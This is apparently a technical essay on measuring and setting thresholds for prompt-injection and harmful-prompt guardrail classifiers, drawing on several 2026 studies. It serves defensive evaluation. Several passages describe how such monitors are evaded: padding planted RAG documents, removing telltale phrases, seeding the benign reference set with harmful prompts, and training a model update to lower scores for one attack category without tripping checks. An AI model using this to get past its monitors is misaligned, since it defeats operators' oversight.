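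On BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted attacks, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on AgentDojo, caught 82.2% of the attacks there and 37.7% on BIPIA.

ProtectAI v2 is the classifier inside LLM Guard, so all three research groups tested it. Its recall at 1% FPR was 2.0% on the PromptShield test, zero on the hard-benign prompts, 0.5% on AgentDojo, 0.7% on BIPIA and 10.1% on τ-bench. It was above 11% on Akinrele and Gowda's conventional collection.

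In those comparisons the attacks changed along with the benign items, but Liu's figures allow a comparison in which only the benign items change. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a developer who used web pages as the benign set could keep that threshold, or lower it, and stay within a 1% false positive rate. Recall on the AgentDojo attacks at "1% FPR" would then be at least 58.6%. With AgentDojo's own harmless outputs as the benign set, recall for the same detector and attacks is 0.5%.

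The false positive rate also depends on which inputs count as benign. Jacob and colleagues count any input without a prompt injection as benign, even if the user is asking for something harmful. That definition is right for a detector of injected instructions but wrong for a jailbreak filter. A tester evaluating a filter meant to catch both would have to remove the harmful requests or count them as attacks.

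### How many benign items a test needs

If a classifier's true FPR is *p* and the items are independent, the probability that it flags none of *n* benign items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Zero false positives on 300 benign items therefore supports an FPR below 1%, but not much lower. Supporting the 0.001% FPR of the invented service's strict threshold takes about 300,000 benign items with no false positives.

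Measuring an FPR takes more data than bounding it. The relative error of a small count is roughly one over its square root, so pinning the rate down to within about 20% requires around 100 false alarms:

| FPR | Benign items needed if none are flagged | Benign items needed to expect 100 false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
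| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000,000 |

Many published tests are far smaller. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 40 benign prompts could still have an FPR of 7%. The PromptShield test has about 24,000 items, including attacks, so its results at 0.05% FPR depend on at most 12 false alarms.

Small samples also make the threshold uncertain. With 339 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% allows three false alarms, so the fourth-highest score sets the threshold. On new prompts from the same source, the true FPR at that threshold would lie between about 0.4% and 2.3% nine times in ten. With 10,000 benign prompts, the range narrows to about 0.85% to 1.2%.

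Repeated items add less information than their number suggests. Liu's AgentDojo test has 585 benign outputs from 195 tool calls, each replayed once for each of three attack templates. If an attack doesn't change an output, the three copies are identical. To stay within 1% FPR, a detector can then flag at most one of the 195, because flagging two would produce six false positives out of 585, or 1.03%. Liu attributes the Llama judge's wide interval to a few high-scoring benign outputs. The intervals treat copies as separate items, so they are probably still too narrow.

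Operators can bound the FPR more easily than outside testers can, because they have plenty of traffic and don't need to label it. At the strict threshold, the invented service flags 150 of 10,000,000 requests, so the FPR would be only 0.0015% even if every flag were false. Operators can't estimate recall this way, because they would have to find the attacks that the classifier missed.

### Tied scores and bare verdicts

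The calculation assumes the tester can move the threshold in small steps. Suppose a classifier gives its top score to 300 of 10,000 benign requests and to 80% of the attacks. A threshold at the top score has an FPR of 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall at 1% FPR is therefore zero, even though the classifier scores most attacks higher than 97% of the benign requests.

Language models that state their confidence as a number often produce such ties. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, without reasoning, and compared the stated number with the probability the model assigned to its verdict. The two scores ranked items similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. But average recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% using the probabilities and only 10.0% using the stated numbers. Recall with the stated numbers was zero on five of the nine collections.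 An operator with access to the probabilities can avoid much of this loss by using them.

Ties can also defeat a sensible rule for choosing thresholds. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply if its wording is too close to that of the emails the agent has retrieved. The aim is to stop injected instructions from spreading between agents. Xiao set a threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, which allows up to three false alarms. There were none, which can only happen if at least four replies shared the highest score. Many of the legitimate tasks called for quoting an email word for word, so high scores were to be expected. The guardrail caught 11 of 19 replies that passed on a working injection at its default threshold, and one of 19 at the new one. (The new threshold also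 let through more false alarms once the legitimate requests changed.)

A guardrail that returns only a verdict has a single operating point. If its FPR is 0.4%, the tester can report recall at 0.4% FPR. If its FPR is 6%, recall at 1% FPR can't be measured. Software that joins ROC points with straight lines will still report a recall at 1% FPR, equal to one sixth of the measured recall. An operator could achieve that recall by ignoring five in every six flags at random, but there seems to be little reason to do so. Reporting the measured recall and FPR together is more useful.

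A reported recall of zero can therefore mean either that benign items score higher than the attacks or that no threshold gives the target false positive rate. Jacob and colleagues mark the second case with a footnote so that readers can tell the two apart.

### An error from interpolation

Testers sometimes need the FPR at a known threshold, which they can get by counting the benign items that score at or above it and dividing by the total number of benign items. DonkeyRail's public code instead looked for the threshold among the points on the ROC curve and, if the exact value was missing, estimated the rate by linear interpolation between the neighbouring points.

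For one version of the guardrail, the code reported an FPR of 0.500036 at a threshold of 0.5, although Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign items, an FPR of 0.0153. This version applies one yes-or-no test of how much of the wording overlaps, so it outputs only two scores, one near 0 and one near 1. The curve has a point at the high score, where the FPR is 1.5%, and another at the low score, where the guardrail flags everything and the FPR is 100%. A threshold of 0.5 lies about halfway between the two scores, so the code reported an FPR about halfway between the two rates. But no reply scores between the two values, so a threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the same replies as a threshold at the high score.

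All 21 published versions had an error of this kind. Counting changed the FPR in 19 of them and only recall in the other two. Most guardrails output many different scores, which keeps the gaps small. For the version that combined three measures of overlap, the FPR fell only from 2.16% to 1.93%. AUROC was unaffected because the ranking was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the error.

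Interpolation is acceptable for making a first guess. Jacob and colleagues used it to propose thresholds, then checked whether the resulting FPR was within 25% of the target and searched further if it wasn't.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

In many of these results, the tester chose the threshold using the same benign items that were used to measure the FPR. The measured FPR is therefore 1% by construction, and does not indicate whether the threshold would give the same rate on other traffic. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues write that they should have used separate validation data, and advise others to do so.

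Membership inference offers some evidence of how much the choice of data for setting a threshold can matter. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) re-examined LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues had proposed as a stronger attack than earlier ones. A real attacker can't set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, because an attacker who knew which were which wouldn't need the attack. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds on substitute models instead, the FPR on the target departed from the intended rate. Precision often fell from near-perfect to much lower, especially when members made up 10% or less of the candidates.

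They also found that retraining the models changed the set of records above a very strict threshold a lot, while the overall ranking was steadier. If guardrails behave the same way, two training runs could produce classifiers that have equal recall at 0.1% FPR but catch rather different attacks, so a single run would be weak evidence that the classifier reliably catches any particular attack.

The remedy is to set the threshold on one benign set and report recall along with the FPR measured on a second benign set. If the threshold was set for a 1% FPR but the measured FPR is 1.8%, the difference is useful to the operator, and calling the result "recall at 1% FPR" would hide it.

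### Why 1%?

The 1% target is a round number, and about the lowest rate that a test with a few hundred benign items can measure. Nothing about guardrails makes it the right target. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, but 1% is hardly easier to justify. At a 1% false positive rate, nearly all of the invented service's flags would be false, even if it caught every attack.

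The false positive rate can be higher per task than per tool output, because an agent's task usually involves several outputs. In Liu's AgentDojo test, one detector flagged 0.9% of clean outputs, which would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 3.5% and would have stopped 12.4%.

For a classifier that only passes requests to a second stage, a 1% FPR may be too strict. On the hard-benign prompts, the word-frequency method caught 23.2% of attacks at 1% FPR and 75.2% at 10%. Recall can rise steeply even over a short range of FPRs. With reasoning, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned detector caught 57.4% of unsupported answers on CovidQA at 1% FPR and 93.6% at 3%. An operator who could accept a 3% FPR would learn little from the recall at 1%.

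Which classifier performs best can also depend on the FPR. Jacob and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model. At 1% FPR, the middle size caught 70.7% of attacks and the largest caught 55.6%. At 0.1% FPR, the middle size caught 34.7% and the largest caught 40.6%. A developer who could pick the rate after seeing the results could recommend either model, so it helps to fix the rate beforehand, or to report results at several rates along with the whole curve, as Carlini and colleagues advise.

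An operator can work out the target FPR from the base rate and the number of false alarms the service can handle. Suppose the invented service used the large PromptShield model, and the model performed as well as it did in its test. At 0.05% FPR, the lowest rate that Jacob and colleagues measured, it would catch about 475 of the 1,000 daily attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at that recall, the FPR would have to be about ten times lower, near 0.005%. Confirming that the model could reach that rate would take a test of more than 60,000 benign items with no false alarms, and recall at the stricter threshold would almost certainly be lower.

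## Why a threshold set in testing may fail in use

The estimate for the large PromptShield model assumes that a threshold set for a 0.05% FPR in testing would give the same rate on the service's own traffic. Operators usually choose a threshold on stored examples and keep it while the users, the attackers and the underlying model change. If the scores of benign requests or attacks change as a result, the operating point changes too.

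### What a new threshold can repair

In use, benign requests can score higher than in testing, so more of them cross the threshold. More attacks can pass below it if their scores fall. The classifier can also stop scoring attacks higher than benign requests.

The invented service shows how much a new threshold would help in each case. Suppose its benign scores and its attack scores each follow a normal distribution, with means and spreads that reproduce its two known operating points. The operator is using the loose threshold when the scores change:

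| Change in scores | FPR, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0% | 90% | 90% |
| Benign scores rise | 3.4% | 90% | 70% |
| Attack scores fall | 1.0% | 41% | 41% |
| Both fall equally | 0.04% | 41% | 90% |
| Attacks score like benign requests | 1.0% | 1% | 1% |

(The rise is half a standard deviation of the benign scores, and each fall is one standard deviation.)

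A new threshold can restore the FPR in every row, because the operator needs only benign scores to set it. It fully restores recall only when benign and attack scores moved together, which leaves their ranking intact. If only one set moved, the two overlap more, and the operator has to accept lower recall or more false alarms. When attack scores fall, for example, restoring 90% recall would raise the FPR to about 9%. This loss is hard to see in AUROC, which drops only from 0.996 to 0.965 while recall more than halves.

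### Updates to the underlying model

A probe reads the internal values of one particular model, so its scores can change whenever the developer updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran each probe, with its threshold unchanged, on the updated model. They tested 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of these on a second data set as well, for a total of 18 cases.

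The FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to the developer's instruction-tuned version. At the invented service, that would raise false alarms from about 100,000 to about 1.5 million a day. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than that in any other case.

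The only large fall in the FPR came between two releases of Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, while AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only AUROC after each update would have approved both changes.

Shire and Kim tested a check of that kind, which raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. They applied it to probes at many layers of the models in their first group of updates. It caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved. A second check, which compares the mean and spread of benign scores before and after the update, caught 91.8% of those cases and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the others. It needs only the stored benign prompts and the new model.

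The frequency of such failures in practice is hard to estimate. The FPR at least doubled or halved in eight of nine cases in the first group, but in only three of nine in the second. The first group is mostly base models and their instruction-tuned successors, all given plain text. The second is mostly later releases and training stages, given prompts in their usual chat format. The second group is probably closer to what a chat service faces, and it is the one that Shire and Kim selected by a rule fixed in advance. Large changes were also less common with a less strict target. The FPR changed by a factor of two or more in six of the 18 cases when thresholds were set for a 5% FPR, compared with 11 at 1%.

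### Harmless prompts that score like attacks

A threshold can also fail because users send kinds of harmless requests that the developer didn't test. Shire and Kim examined this in PIDS-Bench, their benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. It has a main collection of 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and several smaller stress tests. One stress test has 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which are harmless but hard to classify, about subjects such as security and system instructions. Of these, 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, and they wrote the other 600 to be especially difficult.

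They trained three detectors on the main collection, with five random seeds each. The third is a simple model based on word frequencies. These are average results at a threshold of 0.5, except in the last column, which gives the lowest FPR on the public hard-benign prompts at any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above:

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, ordinary test | FPR, public hard-benign | Lowest FPR with F1 ≥ 0.95 |
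|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 24.1% |

Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would give an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public hard-benign prompts. They swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for every seed and found none. The best single run had an FPR of 12.3%.

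In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of all hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore remove few of the false alarms, and a much higher threshold would start to miss attacks.

DeBERTa's tuned thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs, but F1 on the test data stayed close to 0.988. The differences in threshold matter less than they seem to because few ordinary prompts get intermediate scores, so almost any threshold divides them in the same way. The FPR on the public hard-benign prompts varied more, with a mean of 32.8% and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

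Making the scores more accurate as probabilities doesn't help either. Shire and Kim tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant so that its predicted probabilities better match how often it is right. This roughly halved the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy. But it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the available operating points are the same, and the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 didn't change.

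Shire and Kim added 419 hard-benign examples to the training data, similar in style to the prompts they had written for the test. DeBERTa's FPR on their test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public test prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on the prompts Shire and Kim wrote would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The search for a threshold failed because it required an F1 of 0.95 on a test that is half attacks. A service that could tolerate more missed attacks would have more thresholds to choose from. For DistilBERT, Shire and Kim found a threshold that kept the FPR on the full hard-benign set at 5% or less and caught 78.9% of the ordinary attacks. They chose it using the same hard-benign prompts, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results on new prompts.

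The subject of a prompt can also change which error is more common. On legal text, DistilBERT caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of benign items, although that rate varied widely between seeds. On computer code, it caught 43.5% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign items.

### Attacks that lose a telltale feature

Attackers can lower recall without affecting benign scores. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters for systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. Because an attacker may plant a false document in the collection, the filter scores each retrieved document before the language model reads it. In the medical test collection, the planted documents were much shorter than the genuine ones, and a scorer that Kumar and Sahaym had trained caught every planted document without a false alarm.

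They then padded the planted documents to normal length with meaningless text. AUROC was still 0.953, but the scorer missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its deployed threshold. At a threshold chosen to flag 5% of the genuine documents, it missed 32.1%.

Both miss rates come from the same scores. The scorer had learned to give short documents higher scores, so padding the planted documents pulled their scores far below the deployed threshold. Most of them still scored higher than most genuine documents, so AUROC stayed high and a much lower threshold caught about two-thirds of them. But the lower threshold also flagged one genuine document in 20, while the deployed threshold flagged none in this test. Kumar and Sahaym also set the lower threshold using the genuine documents in the test, which an operator couldn't do in advance.

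A more realistic repair, resetting the threshold using genuine documents from other queries, was less effective. In a version of the experiment with ordinary prose as padding, it reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

RAGuard, a published filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt, failed in a way that no threshold could fix. On a different collection, it started with the same AUROC, 0.953, but missed only 19.1% of planted documents, at an FPR of 6.5%. When they removed a telltale phrase from those documents, its AUROC fell to 0.758 and its miss rate rose to 76.3%. With the threshold reset to give a 5% FPR, it would have missed 79.6% of them.

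The padding result shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own scorer, with only 40 questions in each test. A different model, built from decision trees and trained on the same features, missed none of the padded documents.

### Misses with scores near zero

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released detectors (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2) at a 1% FPR on short, standalone prompts, then applied them to documents containing hidden instructions. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the instructions that changed the model's task without including anything openly harmful.

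ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the benign documents and separated attacks from benign documents worse than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.42. When Biswas reset its threshold to give a 1% FPR on those documents, the classifier missed 99.3% of the attacks.

A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge was much better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.91, but missed 80.5% of the same kind of attack at its old threshold. The threshold is probably part of the reason, since the judge's FPR had fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so the threshold could be lowered without the FPR exceeding 1%. Biswas says the threshold is the only reason, but an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show how many attacks score higher than 99% of benign documents, and he reset the thresholds of only the other three detectors.

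The attacks that these detectors missed scored roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on average. Biswas argues that such low scores defeat the common safeguard of sending uncertain cases to a second check. The two-threshold cascade for Gemini works that way, so an attack that scores close to zero would pass without reaching the second stage.

The missed attacks scored near zero partly because the thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A score of 0.003 may not be low for a detector that scores 99% of benign prompts below 0.004. Operators could catch some of these attacks if they defined "uncertain" by how a request ranks among recent benign ones, but this wouldn't help where the detector no longer scores attacks above benign requests.

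### A fall on unseen prompts

Public tests can overstate recall if developers have trained their classifiers on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

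These figures aren't directly comparable, because attacks made up about 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones. A guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the new set. Recall can still be compared using Young's totals. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the difference in mix doesn't fully explain the fall.

The cause of the fall is less certain. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the training data but says he can't prove it. He also wrote the new attacks to sound like plausible professional requests, so they may be harder to detect. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, much smaller than the fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%. Young recorded verdicts but not scores, so we can't tell whether a lower threshold would have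 caught more of the new attacks.

### Resetting the threshold

When benign scores shift, the standard remedy is to collect recent benign requests, score them with the current system and choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts after the updates in their first group, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases. Recall did not always recover. After the update that raised false alarms the most, it was 35.1% at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

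Stored prompts are enough when only the model has changed. If users have started to send different requests, the operator needs new prompts, and someone has to confirm that they are benign.

An operator can save work by skipping the labels and moving the threshold until the classifier flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works if attacks are much rarer than the target FPR. At the loose threshold, the invented service aims to flag 1% of requests, and attacks could account for at most a hundredth of those flags. At the strict threshold, it aims to flag 0.001%, a tenth of the base rate, so attacks could account for all of the flags.

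Shire and Kim set a threshold on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, then adjusted it to flag the same share of traffic as attacks became more common. Recall fell to between 20% and 32% when 5% of prompts were harmful, and to below 7% when 25% were. Keeping the flagged share fixed meant raising the threshold as attacks increased, so the filter missed a larger share of them.

An attacker who can add items to the benign reference set can do the same damage on purpose. When ten of the 1,000 reference prompts were harmful prompts with high scores, the new threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% target allows ten false alarms in 1,000 prompts. The ten harmful prompts used up that allowance, so the threshold was set above the score of every genuinely benign prompt. The operator therefore has to control what goes into the reference set.

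Some services could use a separate threshold for each source, such as emails, web pages and chat messages, because one threshold can give very different results across sources. In PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa flagged 37.0%, 18.3% and 4.7% of the hard-benign prompts from the three public collections. Separate thresholds control only false alarms, so detection may still be poor. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2 needed a threshold of 0.028 for a 1% FPR on short prompts and almost 1 for documents, where it missed nearly every attack. Shire and Kim did not test separate thresholds, and they warn that an attacker may be able to imitate the format with the most lenient one. Each source would also need its own benign sample, large enough to measure the target FPR.

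### Why a steady flag rate doesn't show steady recall

Operators can easily track the flag rate, which is the share of requests that the classifier flags, and a sudden change is a good reason to investigate. A fifteenfold rise like the one after the Mistral update would be obvious within hours. But the flag rate includes both caught attacks and false alarms.

At the invented service's loose threshold, almost all flags are false alarms. If the classifier stopped catching attacks altogether, daily flags would fall by less than 1%, from 100,890 to 99,990, and a rise in the FPR from 1.000% to 1.009% would hide the drop. At the strict threshold, the same failure would cut daily flags from 150 to 100, which an attentive operator might notice.

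A rise in attacks can also hide a loss of recall. If attacks doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day while recall halved from 90% to 45%, the classifier would still catch 900 a day. The flag rate and precision would both look normal, although missed attacks would have risen from 100 to 1,100 a day.

Shire and Kim deliberately produced a failure of this type. They acted as an attacker who controls a model update and trained the model to give one category of harmful prompt lower scores. In all 30 attacked models, the overall FPR stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its value after a clean update. For one of the three categories they targeted, recall fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five runs without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on benign scores.

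Detecting such a loss requires attacks with known labels. Shire and Kim set aside 47 to 99 harmful prompts in each category and compared how many the probe caught before and after each update. In practice, only the operator would know these prompts. The test detected all eight cases in which the stronger version of the attack cut recall by at least ten points, including the three that the other checks missed. However, they designed the test after seeing the results of the attack, and nobody has yet tried to evade it.

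Secret test prompts work well for checking model updates because the attacks stay the same while the model changes. They are much less informative when attackers change their methods. A guardrail could still catch every stored prompt while missing about two-thirds of new attacks, the share Qwen3Guard missed. The operator therefore has to keep adding newly discovered attacks to the test set and audit some of the traffic the classifier passes.

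## Weighting errors by their cost

In the earlier example where attack scores fall, the hypothetical service can restore its 90% recall only by letting the FPR rise from 1% to about 9%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, which neither recall nor FPR measures. The decision-theoretic approach is to assign a cost to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total cost.

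### Expected cost and the best threshold

The expected cost per request has one term for each kind of error:

expected cost = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Doubling both costs doesn't change which threshold is cheapest, so only their ratio matters. If a false alarm costs 1, then a miss costs *r*, the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed attack. This is the cost ratio. The invented service's daily cost is *r* times its missed attacks, plus its false alarms:

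| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 100,090 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 100,990 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 95,100 | 109,990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,100 | 199,990 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds about 118 false alarms for each additional attack caught, so the loose threshold has a lower total weighted error only if a missed attack counts as more than about 118 false alarms. If a missed attack counts as less than 2 false alarms, flagging nothing gives the lowest total weighted error.

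Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold for a score that is a calibrated probability, meaning that a share *p* of the requests with score *p* really are attacks. Passing such a request has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is at least as cheap when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *r*)

At a cost ratio of 118 the threshold is 0.84%, and at 1,000 it is 0.1%. An operator who takes misses that seriously should flag some requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

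Few guardrail scores are calibrated for live traffic, because developers usually train on a much higher share of attacks than a service sees. Elkan proves a correction for this, which is simplest in odds:

odds in use = odds in training × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. On the invented service, a request that scores 0.5 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. For a cost ratio of 118, the right threshold on this classifier's score is 0.988, not 0.0084. This correction assumes that the attacks and benign requests in live traffic are like those in the training data and that only their proportions differ, which is often untrue.

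An operator can also find the best threshold without calibrated scores, from the ROC curve. Operating points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with

slope = (1 − base rate) / (base rate × *r*)

The best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the slope for the invented service is about 10, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra 0.1 percentage points of FPR (10,000 false alarms) raises recall by at least one percentage point (10 attacks).

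If the service's scores follow the normal distributions assumed in the previous section, these are its best thresholds:

| Cost ratio | Best FPR | Recall | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.011% | 22% | 780 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 0.17% | 65% | 350 | 17,400 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 90% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 98% | 21 | 340,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.4% | 99.7% | 3 | 840,000 |

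The loose threshold is almost exactly right for a cost ratio of 1,000, and the strict one is for a ratio of about 3. At a ratio of 118, the two have the same cost, and a threshold between them would roughly halve it, catching about two-thirds of the attacks at an FPR of 0.2%.

### The cost ratio behind a chosen threshold

An operator who never says how many false alarms a miss is worth still acts as if there were some ratio, and outsiders can often estimate it. If the score is a calibrated probability and the threshold is *t*, the implied ratio is (1 − *t*) / *t*. If it isn't calibrated, error counts at neighbouring thresholds give a range. Choosing the strict threshold over the loose one implies that a miss is worth fewer than 118 false alarms, and choosing it over flagging nothing implies that a miss is worth more than 2.

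*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, notes that developers commonly leave the threshold at 0.5. With calibrated scores, that would treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For two of the guardrails, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, which would imply that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the scores were calibrated for a balanced test, a threshold of 0.5 on the invented service would imply that a miss is 9,999 times as bad. Readers therefore can't infer an operator's priorities from a threshold of 0.5 without knowing what the scores mean.

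*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers, gives two thresholds for each classifier it trained. The "optimal" threshold maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus FPR. Like balanced accuracy, this index weights the two rates equally, which implies a cost ratio of missed attacks to false alarms of (1 − base rate) / base rate, or 9,999 on the invented service. The threshold can be optimal only for an operator who would accept nearly 10,000 false alarms to stop one more attack. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, similarly distinguish a model's accuracy, as measured by the Youden index, from its usefulness for decisions.

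The study's "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them. Choosing this threshold implies that avoiding a single miss in the test set is worth any number of false alarms. By the rule of three, a threshold set this way with 300 known attacks could still miss up to about 1% of new attacks of the same kind, or ten a day on the invented service.

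Plain accuracy weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, a ratio of 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. Probably few of the researchers who used it believed the two kinds of error were equally harmful.

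### Measures with costs built in

Speech researchers have scored systems by cost for decades. The US standards institute NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, in which a system must decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, describe the 2024 round as the latest. Its detection cost function is the expected cost formula above, divided by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, always answering yes or always answering no. With the parameters that NIST (2024) chose, this simplifies to

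normalized cost = miss rate + β × FPR

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − assumed base rate) / assumed base rate

NIST set both costs to 1 and used two assumed base rates, 1% and 0.5%, which make β 99 and 199. The main score averages the two results. For a challenge in 2020, NIST had assumed a base rate of 5%, which makes β 19. Teams can't change these values or choose their own threshold. Each team submits a log-likelihood ratio for each recording, which measures how much more probable the recording is if the person is speaking than if not, and NIST applies a threshold of log β.

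A classifier with a normalized cost of 1 is no better than the trivial policy. Under NIST's 2024 parameters, the invented service would score 0.95 at the strict threshold and 1.59 at the loose one. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, β is about 10, and the loose threshold's score falls to 0.20 while the strict threshold's stays at 0.95. A guardrail developer who copied NIST's parameters in this case would therefore choose the wrong threshold.

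NIST also reports the minimum cost, which is the cost at the best possible threshold. The gap between the actual and minimum cost is the loss due to the threshold, and the minimum is the loss due to the ranking. In the earlier example where attack and benign scores fall together, with β at 10, the actual cost rises from 0.20 to 0.59 but the minimum stays at 0.20. When only attack scores fall, the actual cost is 0.69 and the minimum is 0.62.

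A cost curve leaves the cost ratio and base rate open. Its horizontal axis combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

*x* = base rate × *r* / (base rate × *r* + 1 − base rate)

Its vertical axis shows the normalized expected cost, *x* × miss rate + (1 − *x*) × FPR. The normalization divides by the cost of getting everything wrong, whereas NIST divides by the cost of a trivial policy. Each threshold is a straight line from its FPR on the left to its miss rate on the right, and the best threshold at any *x* is the one with the lowest line. Readers have to work out their own *x*. On the invented service, the lines for the strict and loose thresholds cross at *x* = 0.012, so anyone with a cost ratio below 118 has to read the curve in the first 1.2% of its width.

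The H-measure, which the statistician David Hand proposed in 2009, reduces performance to one number without assuming a single cost ratio. Hand objected that AUROC, interpreted as an average cost, weights each cost ratio according to the classifier's own scores, so it would apply different weights to two classifiers for the same job. The H-measure finds the lowest expected cost at each ratio, averages those costs using the same weights for every classifier, and rescales the result so that 1 is perfect.

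Someone still has to choose the weights. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that no fully objective choice exists for all problems. Hand had suggested reporting the H measure twice, once with the researcher's own weights and once with a standard Beta(2,2) distribution over the false alarm's share of the two costs, 1 / (1 + *r*). For unbalanced problems, the paper replaces this standard with a distribution that depends on the base rate. On the invented service, that distribution peaks at a cost ratio of 9,999.

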